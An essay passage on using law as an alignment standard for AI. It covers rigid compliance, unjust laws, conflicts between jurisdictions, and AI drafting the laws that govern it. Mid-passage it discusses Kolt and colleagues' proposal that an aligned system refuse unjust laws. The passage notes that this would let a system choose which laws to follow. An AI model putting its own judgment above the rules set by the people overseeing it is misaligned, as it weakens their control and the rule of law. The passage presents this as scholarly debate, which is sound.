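The law can also require too much of an AI system. Legislators write many rules on the assumption that people will sometimes break them and that the police will not catch everyone. A driverless car that never exceeded the speed limit would not speed up to get a dying passenger to hospital. Some laws are also deeply unjust. A system that obeyed German law at the end of 1935 would have helped to enforce the ban on marriages between Jews and other Germans. Kolt and colleagues say that a properly aligned system would refuse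 to follow laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination, and they suggest international human rights as one possible guide. They also recognise that letting a system choose which laws to follow could undermine the rule of law.

Another objection is that law differs from country to country. An AI agent might manage a contract between a firm in London and a firm in New York, and English and New York law treat good faith differently. The agent could follow the law of the place where it operates, where its servers are, where its developer or user is, or where the people affected live. Courts have rules for choosing among legal systems, and the firms can often specify in their contract which law applies. But most people affected by an AI system have signed no such contract. If the developer chooses for them, it brings its own preference into a standard that it adopted because the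 standard was public.

AI could also change the law that is supposed to guide it. Officials already have AI tools that can draft legislation and judicial opinions. Kolt and colleagues worry that AI systems could, in effect, write the laws that govern AI, which they compare to regulatory capture. In *Aligning AI Agents with Humans through Law as Information*, Nay argues that only humans should make law, including agency rules and new precedents.

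Such a ban would block the most direct route, but AI could still affect the standard by changing what people customarily do. Suppose AI agents come to plan most roofing jobs, and none of them tells the roofers to tie their ladders. A human judge who asks what careful roofers usually do will find that they leave ladders untied. Judge Hand's ruling on the tugs would let her find the whole trade careless, but only if she could learn what care requires from a source other than the trade or an AI adviser.
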